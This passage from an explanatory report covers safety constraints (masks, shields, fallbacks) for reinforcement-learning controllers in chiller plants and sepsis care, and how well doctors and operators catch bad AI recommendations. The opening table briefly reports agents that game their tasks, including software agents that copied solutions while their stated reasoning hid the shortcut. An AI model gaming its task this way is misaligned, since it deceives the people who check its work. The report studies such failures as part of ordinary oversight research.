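| AI Clinician's rare doses and early discharges | A doctor might question a dose, but the reward and policy don't show the cause | Simulated patients, compared with medical records, exposed both | No network to study; the counts behind each recommendation showed how few cases supported it |
| Chiller network that ignored its settings | No | Changing one setting at a time exposed it | Could show that the settings had little influence, but with more work |
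| CoinRun agent that ran to the end | No, because the stated reward was correct | Moving the coin exposed it | Could suggest which features to test |
| Software agents that copied solutions | Only if someone recognised the copied code | Records of the agents' actions exposed it | May help when the stated reasoning hides the shortcut |

The successful tests had to change the familiar conditions, not just run the system for longer, and the main difficulty is knowing what to change. A readable policy can suggest what to change, as it did with the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives another example, from a small grid world where the goal and the lava never moved during training. The agent's decision tree showed that it had learned a route suited only to that layout. The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and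 the agent got stuck.

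## How far action constraints limit a system nobody can read

Unlike the tests that exposed faults in the AI Clinician and the early chiller network, a limit on the system's output doesn't depend on somebody thinking of the right thing to change. If a program rejects every chiller setpoint above 52°F, none will reach the plant, whatever the networks have learned. People willing to run an unreadable network often rely on such limits.

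The case for limiting what the system can recommend is strong. But a plant's staff mostly care about the effects of a recommendation, such as warm water or an overloaded line. A program can rule out those effects in advance only if it has a correct model of how the plant responds.

Some systems only discourage constraint violations. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, lists both penalties in the reward and filters that block unsafe actions. A penalty is just one term in the reward, so the system may still violate a constraint if the gain in other terms outweighs the penalty.

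### Masks, shields and fallbacks

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to enforce a limit. *Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the system chooses, as BCOOLER does when it applies the action constraints to its candidates. *Action replacement* checks the chosen action and, if it is forbidden, substitutes a permitted one, which can be random or come from a simple failsafe controller. *Action projection* changes a forbidden action to the closest permitted one, so a setpoint of 54°F would become 52°F. In simulated tests with a pendulum and a small four-rotor aircraft, all three methods kept the systems safe, and replacement gave the best average performance.

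To enforce a fixed limit such as 52°F, the program needs only the recommendation and the limit. A rule such as "the tank must never overflow" is harder to enforce, because an action can be harmless now and still make an overflow unavoidable later. A *shield* is a separate component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety rule. To enforce rules about the future, it needs a model of the plant.

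*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learning system controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in an unknown way.

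The shield can ignore the heating. It needs only the water level, the valve's setting and how long the valve has had that setting. In whole litres, the level must stay between 1 and 99. Suppose the valve opens at level $L$. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in every second, nothing flows out, and the valve can't close for three seconds. Opening is therefore safe only if

$$L + 3\times 2 \le 99, \quad\text{so}\quad L \le 93 .$$

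Closing the valve could cost the tank 1 litre per second for three seconds, so it is safe only if

$$L - 3\times 1 \ge 1, \quad\text{so}\quad L \ge 4 .$$

Leaving the valve as it is commits the tank for only one second, so those limits are wider. This gives the following rules for a valve that has kept its setting long enough to change:

| Water level (litres) | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
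|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2–3 | Either | Must stay open |
| 4–93 | Either | Either |
| 94–97 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 98–99 | Must stay closed | Must close |

The guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so retraining can't weaken it. But the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only tanks that behave as the model assumes. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, the valve can open at 93 litres and the level can reach 102. A gauge that reads one litre low is also enough to break the rule, because the shield then allows the valve to open when the tank holds 94 litres.

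Krasowski and colleagues state the general conditions for hard guarantees of this kind. The model must cover everything relevant that the real system could do, the system must start in a safe state, and the program must be able to observe that state. The check may reject some safe actions but must never accept a dangerous one. Without such a model, these guarantees aren't available. BCOOLER's developers had no accurate simulation of their plant, so they could not have built a shield like this for its water temperature.

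A shield that replaces actions also works with a network that has finished training. The shield has to stay on, because the network may never have learned to avoid forbidden actions. An operator who sees only the corrected recommendation can't tell how often the network proposed something dangerous, so the screen should also show a count of replacements.

A fallback hands control to something simpler, such as the hand-written rules at BCOOLER's plant. In Google's data centres, according to DeepMind (2018), the system switches gradually to a neutral state if it breaks a safety limit, to prevent sudden changes. A fallback that starts after a breach can't prevent that breach, and even an earlier one may come too late. If the water tank's valve opened at 96 litres one second ago, no other controller can rule out an overflow. To guarantee safety, a program has to check before every action that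 the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on the recommendation | No forbidden setting goes out | People wrote the rule correctly, and any sensor readings in it are right |
| Shield with a model of the plant | The plant stays within the rule | The model covers the plant's real behaviour, and the plant starts in a safe state |
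| Filter on the networks' predictions | Nothing for certain | The predictions must be right for the limit to hold |
| Fallback after a breach | A simpler controller takes over | The plant can still recover, and the simpler controller is safe |
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing for certain | The penalty must outweigh whatever the system gains from a breach |

### The chiller plant's 59 action and 24 outcome constraints

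Luo and colleagues required BCOOLER to always satisfy its 59 action constraints but tolerated small violations of the 24 outcome constraints, which depend on the networks' predictions.

Even a perfectly enforced action constraint limits only the command, not the actual temperature of the water. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2°F low instead of 2°F high, a setpoint of 45°F would have satisfied a limit of 45°F but produced water at 47°F.

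Writing the rules took more work than enforcing them. The facility managers, who could recognise a violation when they saw one, struggled to list every rule in advance. They had never had to state their rules so exactly, and some were complicated. One rule kept a temperature at or below

$$\min\left(h_3,\; 3+\max\left(h_1,\; \min\left(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\right)\right)\right),$$

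where the letters stand for a mixture of sensor readings and values that the managers chose and could change. Suppose $l_1=50$, $h_1=44$, $l_2=60$, $h_2=80$ and $h_3=52$. The limit is then 50°F when $o_1$ is 70, and 47°F when $o_1$ is 80. An operator could have full access to this constraint without knowing what the limit was that afternoon, so a screen should show its current value as well.

Sensible rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires a flow of at least 3,000 gallons per minute, another limits each pump to 1,400, and a third allows only two pumps. Two pumps can deliver at most 2,800, so no setting satisfies all three rules. Luo and colleagues found such conflicts when some control cycles produced no permitted action. They identified the rules responsible and worked with Trane to fix them.

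Other limits were too tight but still left some actions available. The engineers found these by comparing BCOOLER's choices with the old controller's. Several times, the old controller had used settings that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. Some outcome limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, so the number of breaches depends on how well people set the limits as well as on how well the controller works.

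The engineers also found sensors that reported in different units from the constraints, so a program could enforce a constraint exactly as written without protecting anything.

Managers could recognise a bad situation more easily than they could define one, so engineers might ask them for examples instead of rules. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, start with a trained system and have experts label its choices as desirable or undesirable. One undesirable choice was to send data more slowly over a connection that was almost clear. A program fits a decision tree to the labels, which the experts can read and correct. The engineers then retrain the system with a lower reward whenever the tree classifies a choice as undesirable.

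Undesirable choices became much rarer in all three case studies, though performance fell slightly in one. The penalty still doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid such choices. A plant could instead use the tree as a mask to block them, but it would then strictly enforce a rule that is only approximately right.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

A fixed limit on a drug dose is hard to set in intensive care because the right dose depends on the patient. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead defined four dangerous combinations of condition and treatment for the AI Clinician. The team, which included Komorowski, based them on expert opinion and published research. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much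 fluid a patient has.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Treatment | Times the condition occurred | How often doctors gave this treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Untreated fluid shortage | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
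| Too much fluid | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Doctors made one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the records, and the AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. It did better than the doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference on untreated fluid shortage was not statistically significant.

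The comparison may be unfair to the doctors. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less severely ill, so their doctors may have tolerated it on purpose. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure. The records also include some dying patients whose doctors did not treat their low blood pressure.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, compared with the 100 points the original reward gave for survival. Hazardous choices fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new total includes the penalties.

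This is a small improvement for choices that the researchers considered obviously dangerous. All four rules use only the dose and recorded measurements, so a mask could have removed all 18,929. The mask would also have blocked high doses for the few patients who need them. A decision-support system could display a warning instead, which would allow exceptions but rely on the doctor to notice it.

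The rules also don't catch a fault that Ji and colleagues found in the AI Clinician, which often recommended vasopressors in situations where doctors usually gave none. Such a recommendation breaks one of the four rules only if the dose is the maximum and the patient's blood pressure is already above 95.

A rule that checks each dose separately can miss a dangerous sequence. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a neural network on records from the same hospital database and looked for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. The network chose among five dose levels, from 0 to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Each level is permitted, but a jump between the lowest and the highest in one step can make blood pressure fall or rise dangerously. Doctors had made such a jump in 2.6% of 2,160 test patients, compared with 35% for the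 network's policy.

Jia and colleagues gave the network the latest change in dose as an extra input and penalized large jumps in dose during training. The share of patients with a maximum jump fell to 7.9%. The policy's estimated reward also fell, from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the doctors, so the policy lost about three-quarters of its estimated advantage over them.

The penalty applied only to changes above 0.75. A jump from the second-lowest dose, 0.04, to the highest is a change of 0.746, so it was neither penalized nor counted. A mask could enforce a lower cap exactly if the program records the previous dose, but someone would still have to choose the cap.

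### Constraints that people can read and edit

Engineers usually store a shield as a large table of permitted actions, which can be as hard to understand as a network. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn the table into small decision trees. They first calculate each action's risk, which is the probability that the system will break the safety rule even if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks actions above a chosen risk threshold.

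One tree then sorts situations into four groups. In a *safe* situation, every action's risk is below the threshold, and in a *critical* one, only some actions' risks are. In a *dangerous* situation, every action's risk is above the threshold, although nothing has gone wrong yet. In an *unsafe* situation, the system has already broken the rule. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of situation, and a diagram shows how a blocked action could lead the system to break the rule. In a simulated walk across slippery ice, for example, the diagram showed that a step north carried an 8% risk of falling into a hole, just above the 7.5% threshold.

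For a simulated three-lane motorway with changing speeds, the full table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree needed 555 nodes. With the new method, the first tree had 57 nodes and the second had 45 on average. The first tree reproduces the shield's categories exactly, so it avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate a model.

The trees explain only the shield, not why the network prefers one permitted action to another. When every action exceeds the risk threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. The trees are small partly because people supply useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the trees.

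*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 26 people in which a robot explained why its shield had replaced an action. Participants understood the robot's movements better when the shield also took their preferred route into account than with explanations alone.

People can also check an outcome constraint more easily if they can read the prediction behind it. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (Colen, Schram and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation of the electron accelerator at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. The controller sets the field strength in a row of metal cavities to give the beam a target energy while limiting heat or emergency shutdowns. According to known physics, the energy gain is the sum of each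 cavity's field strength times its length. The program learned an equation of this form from data, and the researchers confirmed that its numbers agreed with the correct values.

Colen and colleagues ran each method 24 times on the hardest task, which had 197 cavities and a target energy of 1,050 million electronvolts, with a tolerance of 2 million either way. The final energy was within the tolerance in 22 runs with the readable equation, all 24 with a neural network predicting the energy, and 4 with only a penalty in the reward for missing the target.

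The equation guided training but did not block any settings, which is why two runs could miss. Once people have confirmed such an equation, a program could use it to check every setting before sending that setting to the accelerator. The energy limit would then be almost as firm as an action constraint, as long as the real accelerator matched the equation.

Operators may also need to change a limit quickly. *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications* (Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, 2026) proposes storing rules in a graph that people can read and edit. The graph would contain conditions for using each action, hard constraints and softer preferences. If an operator added a rule against using a tool during maintenance, a filter would apply it at the next decision, without retraining. Some retraining might still be needed after a change to a preference, or after a new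 constraint that removes many of the actions the system normally uses.

No experiments have tested the proposal. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can have no effect, or the wrong one, if its terms don't match what the system observes. For example, a robot that can't detect fragility can't follow a rule about fragile objects. BCOOLER already has a simpler version of this idea, a readable configuration listing constraints that the program checks in every cycle. Quick edits are also risky because a mistaken rule takes effect as fast as a correct one.

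### Harms that remain within the limits

Constraints can rule out harms that people have described exactly, such as a forbidden setpoint or, with a correct model, an overflowing tank, but they can't make the system choose well among the remaining actions. BCOOLER's action constraints still leave about 100,000 candidate actions, and the early network that ignored its settings could have satisfied all 59 constraints while wasting energy.

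Rules that limit excessive treatment also don't prevent undertreatment. Two of the four sepsis hazards involve giving too little treatment, so the rules have to cover inaction as well.

Optimisation can make a badly chosen limit more dangerous. BCOOLER sometimes raised the supply water to its 45°F limit to save energy. If the safe maximum had been 44°F, BCOOLER would have exceeded it, while cautious hand-written rules might never have let the water get warm enough for anyone to notice the mistake.

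How much operators need to know about the network's reasoning therefore depends on the worst action that the limits permit. In a well-constrained chiller plant, that action may mostly waste electricity, and the staff can switch the controller off when the bill rises. In intensive care, the limits must permit both a zero dose and a high dose of vasopressor because different patients need them, and for many patients at least one of those doses could be fatal.

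## What operators notice and do with the information shown

When the limits still permit a fatal dose, the patient's safety depends on a doctor noticing and rejecting the bad recommendation. A more informative screen might help doctors understand the system's priorities and reject bad advice, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other. A doctor can describe the system's priorities correctly and still accept a wrong dose, or reject it on medical grounds while knowing nothing about the system.

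### Reward bars and saliency maps

For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who were not majoring in computer science and had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damaging allies.

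One group saw reward bars, which show how much reward of each type the agent predicts for each action. Another group saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the score. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

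Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. When the researchers combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than people who had not. The same comparison for saliency maps showed a weaker difference that could be due to chance.

The reward bars showed a fault in the agent's predictions. The agent often predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, although after training it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. The training method caused these predictions by assuming that the agent would keep making the occasional random moves it made while learning. Only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw reward bars noticed that the penalties were unfounded, and nobody else did. Saliency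 maps helped people notice other things. Of the 15 participants who wrote that the agent behaved differently when close to destruction, about two-thirds had seen the maps.

Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays predicted worst and the control group predicted best. In one of these cases, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and a control participant guessed correctly using that simple rule. A participant with both displays tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the targets' health, and chose the wrong target. People with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

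At another decision, the extra information helped. Everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, apparently because they overlooked how much the agent's own health mattered, which the maps could show. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people need different explanations in different situations, and suggest offering them on demand. An operator would then have to know when to ask for an explanation, which is hardest when a bad recommendation looks normal.

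### Working out an agent's priorities

Reward bars have done better in studies where people judge an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated motorway and to play Pacman. They showed online participants either typical moments of each agent's behaviour or a *policy summary*, which shows the moments when the choice of action mattered most. Half the participants also saw reward bars for those moments. All participants then judged which of two goals the agent prioritised, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane.

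Reward bars improved accuracy in both the motorway environment (127 participants) and Pacman (159 participants). Policy summaries improved overall accuracy only in Pacman, though on the motorway they may have helped when two priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When participants saw bars with summaries, 55% of answers about these two priorities were right, compared with 44% when they saw bars with typical moments. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference could be due to chance.

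For the Pacman agents, a list of reward weights would have been a poor substitute for the bars. One agent had a weight of 1 on every part of its reward. A normal pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, but the agent concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Even the researchers had to watch several full games, with the Q-values, to work out what each agent preferred.

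Amitai and colleagues ran two motorway studies. In the first, which had 115 participants, people correctly identified 64% of an agent's preferences when they saw both reward bars and videos comparing the chosen action with an alternative. The figure was 45% with bars alone, 42% with videos alone and 31% with a plain summary of the agent's behaviour. The results were almost the same in the second study, in which 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation.

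However, 26 of those 49 people ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the videos first, although they did worst with videos alone. Participants were about equally confident whichever display they saw. Septon and colleagues likewise found that greater accuracy did not make people more satisfied. A plant that chose its display by asking operators which they preferred could easily pick the less informative one.

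These tasks suit reward bars particularly well. A participant who has to say whether an agent prefers speed or the right-hand lane can look at a chart with one bar for each. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the bars look more useful than they would be for other tasks. An operator usually has to decide whether a particular setpoint is wrong, which the bars don't show directly.

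Predicting behaviour is closer to an operator's job. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations that answer questions about teams of agents, such as when an agent will do something or why it did not do something else. Participants answered more prediction questions correctly with these explanations than with an older method, for all three kinds of question tested. They did not have to accept or reject any advice.

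### How advice changes a prescription

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), including Komorowski, measured doctors' decisions directly in an experiment. They showed 86 intensive-care doctors the records of real sepsis patients on a computer and had them choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for each patient for the next hour. The AI recommendations came from the AI Clinician.

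Each doctor worked through four practice cases and 12 main ones. In some cases, they saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw what doctors had prescribed to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the prescriptions.

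| Added information | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did. Doctors' experience and general attitude to AI also made little or no difference.

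The explanation was weak. The screen listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the group the AI Clinician had matched them with. From this list, a doctor could see why the program put the patient in that group, but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors commented that the measurements made no physiological sense as reasons. A prediction of how each dose would affect the patient's blood pressure might have influenced doctors more.

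More influence would not necessarily have been better. The experiment can't show whether the AI moved doctors towards better or worse treatment, because nobody knows the ideal doses for these patients. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed advice more closely when it came with an explanation, good or bad. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

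This would be a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor advice on psychiatric drugs.

### Stopping unsafe doses

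Doctors were much better at rejecting bad advice in a simulated ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor examined six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctors could change their prescriptions. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

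Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. Including referrals to a senior colleague raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The study's abstract describes these referrals as rejections too, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion has not yet rejected the recommendation.

Both percentages matter, because a doctor who stopped every recommendation would catch every unsafe dose but make the system useless. What they mean in practice also depends on how often the system is wrong. In this experiment, one recommendation in three was unsafe. The second half of the table applies the same percentages to 1,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong one time in 100.

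| | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment: 76 unsafe recommendations | 63 | 13 |
| Experiment: 152 safe recommendations | 44 | 108 |
| Better system: 10 unsafe recommendations | 8 | 2 |
| Better system: 990 safe recommendations | 287 | 703 |

In the experiment, most of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe. With the better system, only about 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. If doctors found that their objections were nearly always unnecessary, they would probably object less often and might then miss more of the rare dangerous doses. The experiment could not test this, because each doctor saw only six recommendations in about an hour.

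Doctors could stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's doses. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, so doctors had more room to adjust. Festor and colleagues report that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

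Requests for help rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so a ward with no senior colleague available at night would lose some of the protection that asking for help provides. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

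The 83% is probably higher than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The AI Clinician's suspected errors are often less obvious, such as a vasopressor for a patient who would normally get none. The researchers had also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients, which would encourage caution. The doctors had no competing emergencies or time pressure.

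The 29% is harder to interpret. "Safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and doctors' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. Doctors may have had good reason to disagree with some of the safe recommendations they stopped.

### Where the doctors looked

Supporters of explanations expect a doctor who sees a strange dose to read the explanation, find a flaw in it and reject the dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested part of this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), using the 19 doctors, out of 38, whose eye movements they could record reliably.

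The screen showed four explanations around the recommendation. One described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the Q-values. Another gave the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon. A third listed the five most important measurements, and the fourth listed the three past cases that had most influenced the recommendation.

Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the difference to the recommendation itself. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, which was not a statistically significant difference. Doctors also didn't look back significantly more at the monitor or the charts to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from what they already knew.

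Explanations may still help. The rise from 75 to 94 is 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and a sample of 19 doctors is too small to distinguish a modest increase from none. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment did not measure how many unsafe doses doctors would have stopped without them.

The explanations were also the same for safe and unsafe recommendations, so a doctor who read them carefully could not have found the warning a real system might give, such as a predicted rise in mortality or a very small advantage over other doses. The researchers did this to avoid needing many more groups, and they list it as a limitation.

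The doctors' opinions again did not predict their behaviour well. Of the four explanations, the one based on past cases got the most attention relative to its size on the screen, but the lowest usefulness rating, 1.4 out of 4. It contained a lot of text, so it may have taken longer to read.

### Whether people notice the active objective

An operator can use a displayed objective only after noticing it. Researchers have studied a similar problem in cockpits for decades. An airliner's autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or following a planned descent, and short labels on the main display show which ones are active. *Mode awareness* means knowing the active modes and what the aircraft will do in them.

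In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches in an autopilot mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. During one approach, the experimenter secretly switched the autopilot to a mode that holds a chosen rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off its path.

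A later study recorded where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during an hour-long simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers, from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, planned to change a mode label artificially at three points in the flight to see whether the pilots noticed (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves and missed changes that the automation made on its own. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that some pilots looked directly at labels that made no sense in the situation but showed no surprise or confusion and did not intervene.

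People may also look less at their instruments when a machine is in control. Sarter describes a 1978 experiment in which seven airline pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator, some by hand and some with the autopilot. They looked at the flight director, an instrument that guides the pilot along the planned path, 73% of the time when flying by hand and 52% of the time with the autopilot.

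Plant operators face a slower version of the problem. If someone changed a chiller controller's objective from saving energy to protecting equipment, the label on the screen would change, but the first recommendations might look ordinary, so operators could keep judging them by the old objective for hours. They would have more time than pilots to notice the change. But if the objective changed only twice a year, it would nearly always be the one they expected, and they might have less reason to check the label.

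A better display would show that the objective had changed, who changed it, and the recommendation under both the old and new objectives. For instance, it could show that the new objective raises this afternoon's setpoint by 2°F. Operators already watch temperatures, as pilots watch speed and altitude, so they would be more likely to notice the new objective's effect than its name. Asking operators to confirm the change would help less if confirming became a habit.

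Comparing independent readings also helps people find faults. In another simulator experiment that Sarter describes, the airspeeds on the captain's and first officer's displays slowly diverged. Among six two-person crews, pilots who spent more time checking the other pilot's display found the discrepancy sooner. A plant could make a similar comparison easy by showing the controller's predicted water temperature next to the measured one.

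Some researchers propose tracking where people look and making a neglected display more prominent. Sarter warns that a computer would have to determine whether someone's attention was appropriate in the circumstances, and that repeatedly changing the display could confuse people.

### Goals, reasoning and projections

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a widely used three-level model of what an automated assistant should show. At the first level, the assistant shows its goal, current state and proposed action. The second level adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The third adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

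| Level | What BCOOLER could show |
|---|---|
| Goal and action | "Minimise energy over the next 15 minutes", with the 12 recommended settings |
| Reasoning | Which constraints removed the cheaper candidates |
| Projection | The 25 predictions, with the spread among the ten networks |

Surface-level transparency covers the first level. It covers only part of the second, because it includes the constraints but not how they affected a particular choice. The predicted consequences that some researchers want displayed belong to the third level.

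Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with people who directed groups of uncrewed vehicles. An assistant proposed a best plan and a backup for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at the first level, eight with reasoning added, and eight with projections and uncertainty added as well. In three of every eight missions, the assistant's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

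When participants saw more levels, they made better decisions and trusted the assistant more, without taking longer or having a greater workload. This is better evidence for transparency than the sepsis experiments provide, because it includes cases where people had to reject the assistant's first choice.

The difference may come from the kind of error. The participants had information that pointed to a better plan, so seeing the assistant's reasoning could help them notice what it left out. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient has cancer could use an explanation to check whether the system's inputs include that fact. The explanation would help much less if neither the doctor nor the system had the missing fact.

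Mercado and colleagues' result doesn't show that each added level of transparency helps in every job. Anderson and colleagues found that extra information could make predictions worse, even though their displays were also accurate. The vehicle operators in Mercado's study compared two complete plans, while the people watching the game in Anderson's study had to combine several charts and maps for each of four targets. The layout and the number of choices may matter as much as the level of transparency.

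### Control rooms

Control-room experiments come closest to a plant operator's job, but they usually compare a support system with no support system. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) asked 47 participants to deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had a system that detected abnormal conditions and recommended specific procedures and values. The system combined reinforcement learning with a cause-and-effect diagram built from expert knowledge and physical equations.

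Participants who used the system reported less workload and were more aware of the plant's condition in the scenarios tested. The researchers also recorded eye movements, smartwatch readings and every action, partly to predict which participants would fail to handle a fault. They propose that the system could then step in more actively, for example by asking permission to carry out the recovery itself.

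The comparison doesn't show which part of the support helped. The system provided a diagnosis, a procedure and recommended values together, and a participant could benefit from a correct procedure without understanding the recommendation. To measure the effect of transparency, researchers would have to give both groups the same advice and show only one group the reasons for it.

A study of nuclear plant operation that Abbas and colleagues summarise has the same limitation. Its participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators. When a system helped them identify the right procedure in abnormal conditions, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time than without it. The researchers also warned that too much information could make decisions worse.

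### From volunteers to trained operators

Results from games probably underestimate trained operators' ability to spot a bad recommendation. Students who had never seen the strategy game had little besides the displays to judge a move by. The doctors knew what a normal dose was and mostly recognised extreme doses without help. An experienced chiller operator would similarly question a setpoint of 30°F, whatever explanation the screen showed.

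However, the same results may overestimate how carefully operators would study an explanation. Anderson and colleagues gave participants up to 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one, which is longer than BCOOLER's entire five-minute cycle. Participants were also there to look at the displays, while an operator must also deal with alarms, telephone calls and other equipment. Google's and Swissgrid's operators found that even following recommendations took too much of their time.

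Most of these studies also lasted no more than an hour or two, which is too short for people to learn how a system tends to behave, or to stop checking it after months of good advice. The pilots are a partial exception. They had years of experience with their automation and still missed mode changes, so experience with a system does not by itself make people watch its settings.

Tests of the explanations have also been limited. Gajcin and colleagues write that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as small grid worlds and Atari games. Reward bars may work well for a motorway with three goals, but nobody can infer from that how operators would read 25 predictions about a chiller plant.

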